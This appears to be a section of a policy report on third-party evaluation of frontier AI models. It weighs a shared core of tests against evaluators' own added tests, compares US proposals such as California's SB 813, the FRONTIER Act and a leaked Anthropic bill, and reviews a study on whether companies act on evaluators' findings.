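Under common criteria, evaluators run the same tests, so their scores are comparable, but they also overlook the same things. The way to keep scores comparable while overlooking less is to require a common core of tests and have each evaluator add some of its own.

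The table shows three ways of dividing an evaluator's effort between the shared core and its own tests. In each, one evaluator on its own misses the flaw 30% of the time. If the core misses the flaw, it misses it for every evaluator, while the evaluators' own tests miss it independently of one another.

| Arrangement | Core misses the flaw | An evaluator's own tests miss it | One evaluator misses it | Two evaluators both miss it |
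|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core only | 30% | No own tests | 30% | 30% |
| Large core, few own tests | 40% | 75% | 30% | 22.5% |
| Small core, many own tests | 60% | 50% | 30% | 15% |

A second evaluator that runs only the core questions may catch a mistake in how the first one ran them, but it adds no other protection. Giving evaluators more freedom by shrinking the core helps, but it also makes scores noisier. Halving the number of core questions widens the margin of error by about 40%.

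Evaluators' own tests also make it harder for developers to train for the evaluation, because they don't know in advance which tests the assigned evaluator will add. This uncertainty also makes it harder for a small company to plan its budget, so the criteria should limit the time and money these tests can take. The tests have no agreed pass mark, so a bad result should lead to further investigation instead of automatic failure. Tests that reveal important flaws can be added to the next version of the core.

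### What current proposals require

Several American proposals would create a market of outside evaluators. They differ in whether evaluators need a licence and in how they protect evaluators' independence, but none would both assign evaluators at random and pay them centrally.

#### California's independent verification organisations

California's SB 813, a bill introduced by state senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, was an early attempt to license private organisations now known as independent verification organisations. In its original form, the bill would have let the state's attorney general approve several of them for three years at a time, after considering their testing plans and their independence from the AI industry. The attorney general could have withdrawn approval from any that failed to control the risks.

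Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have received some legal protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. That protection could appeal to a small company that fears lawsuits. But developers could have chosen their own verifiers, and a lenient verifier would have provided the same legal protection as a strict one. By October 2026, according to CalMatters, California wanted audits to be mandatory.

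#### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It went to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists no later action as of early September. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

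The bill has two levels of outside review, both for companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer counts as "large" if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety plan. The auditor would need relevant expertise but no licence. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee can't depend on the findings.

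A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its safety measures are good enough. At least every six months, the organisation would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. To get a licence, it would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding. It could lose the licence if its methods became obsolete, or if it failed to give proper warning about a model it had verified that turned out to be inadequately protected.

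The developer needs only one verification organisation, which it chooses and pays. The department can order another assessment to check the findings, like the re-checks in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't require random checks. Gujarat's old system also threatened auditors with the loss of their approval, and they filed false reports anyway. Banning fees that depend on the findings doesn't solve this either, because a lenient evaluator can still hope to be hired again.

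Under the bill, each applicant for an evaluator's licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the department sets minimum requirements. Whether different organisations' findings would be comparable depends on how detailed those requirements are.

Licensed organisations would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. This would make it easier for small evaluators to enter the market but would remove a reason to be careful, so re-checks would be more important.

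Arcee AI is far below both levels. The bill could still affect small companies if it creates more evaluators for them to hire, or if the largest developers take up all the evaluators' time. The bill would require the government to report each year on how many licensed organisations exist and whether they can meet demand. It would also stop states from imposing their own auditing duties for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets.

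#### The Anthropic bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. It would override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was too imprecise and would be rewritten.

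If evaluators did not need licences, new ones could start work sooner, which could shorten waits and lower prices for small developers. But customers would have to judge an evaluator's quality themselves, and no authority could stop a bad one from working by revoking its licence. Voluntary accreditation could partly make up for the lack of licences if enough customers insisted on it.

#### The evaluators' letter

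The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of September 2026 doesn't mention licences, but it has the strictest conditions on independence of these proposals and is the only one to ask each company to use several evaluators. Under its conditions, frontier companies should not own or govern their evaluators or do other significant business with them. They should also bring in evaluators with different expertise and let those evaluators say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

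The letter also calls for funding arrangements that assure evaluators they won't lose their funding after a critical report. A central fund would do this, but the letter doesn't propose one and lets the companies choose their evaluators. Its conditions cover only frontier companies. Many of its signatories lead or work for evaluation organisations, which would gain business if those companies accepted the conditions.

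The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse is closer to the Gujarat system than any of these, but it is opt-in, so the companies with the most to hide could stay out.

### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Even honest, independent evaluations do little good if developers ignore them. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence of how companies responded to evaluations. The researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 findings as potential safety hazards, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk.

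For 154 of those 179 findings (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 hazards in some form, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% figure shows that outsiders usually can't tell whether anything changed in response to a finding. Companies may still have acted on some of those findings. A developer may fix a problem quietly or without crediting the evaluator, and publishing details of a new safeguard can help attackers. The figure also covers only frontier developers. A small company might respond more often because it needs to win customers' trust, or less often because it has nobody free to do the work.

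Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix the problems testers find and a clear division of responsibilities. The scope of the duty also matters. The center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

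The Gujarat experiment supports Bogen's argument. More accurate reports led to less pollution mainly at plants that faced severe penalties, while those slightly over the limit had little reason to change. An AI evaluation is likewise most useful when a bad result has consequences, such as a delayed release or a lost contract.

The FRONTIER Act would give a very large developer 14 days to tell its verification organisation how it will correct each problem. The organisation would then have another seven days to say whether the plan is good enough. A bank or hospital could put similar deadlines in its contract with a small developer. Writing the reply would take the developer a few hours per problem, but fixing a serious flaw and repeating the test could cost more than the original evaluation.
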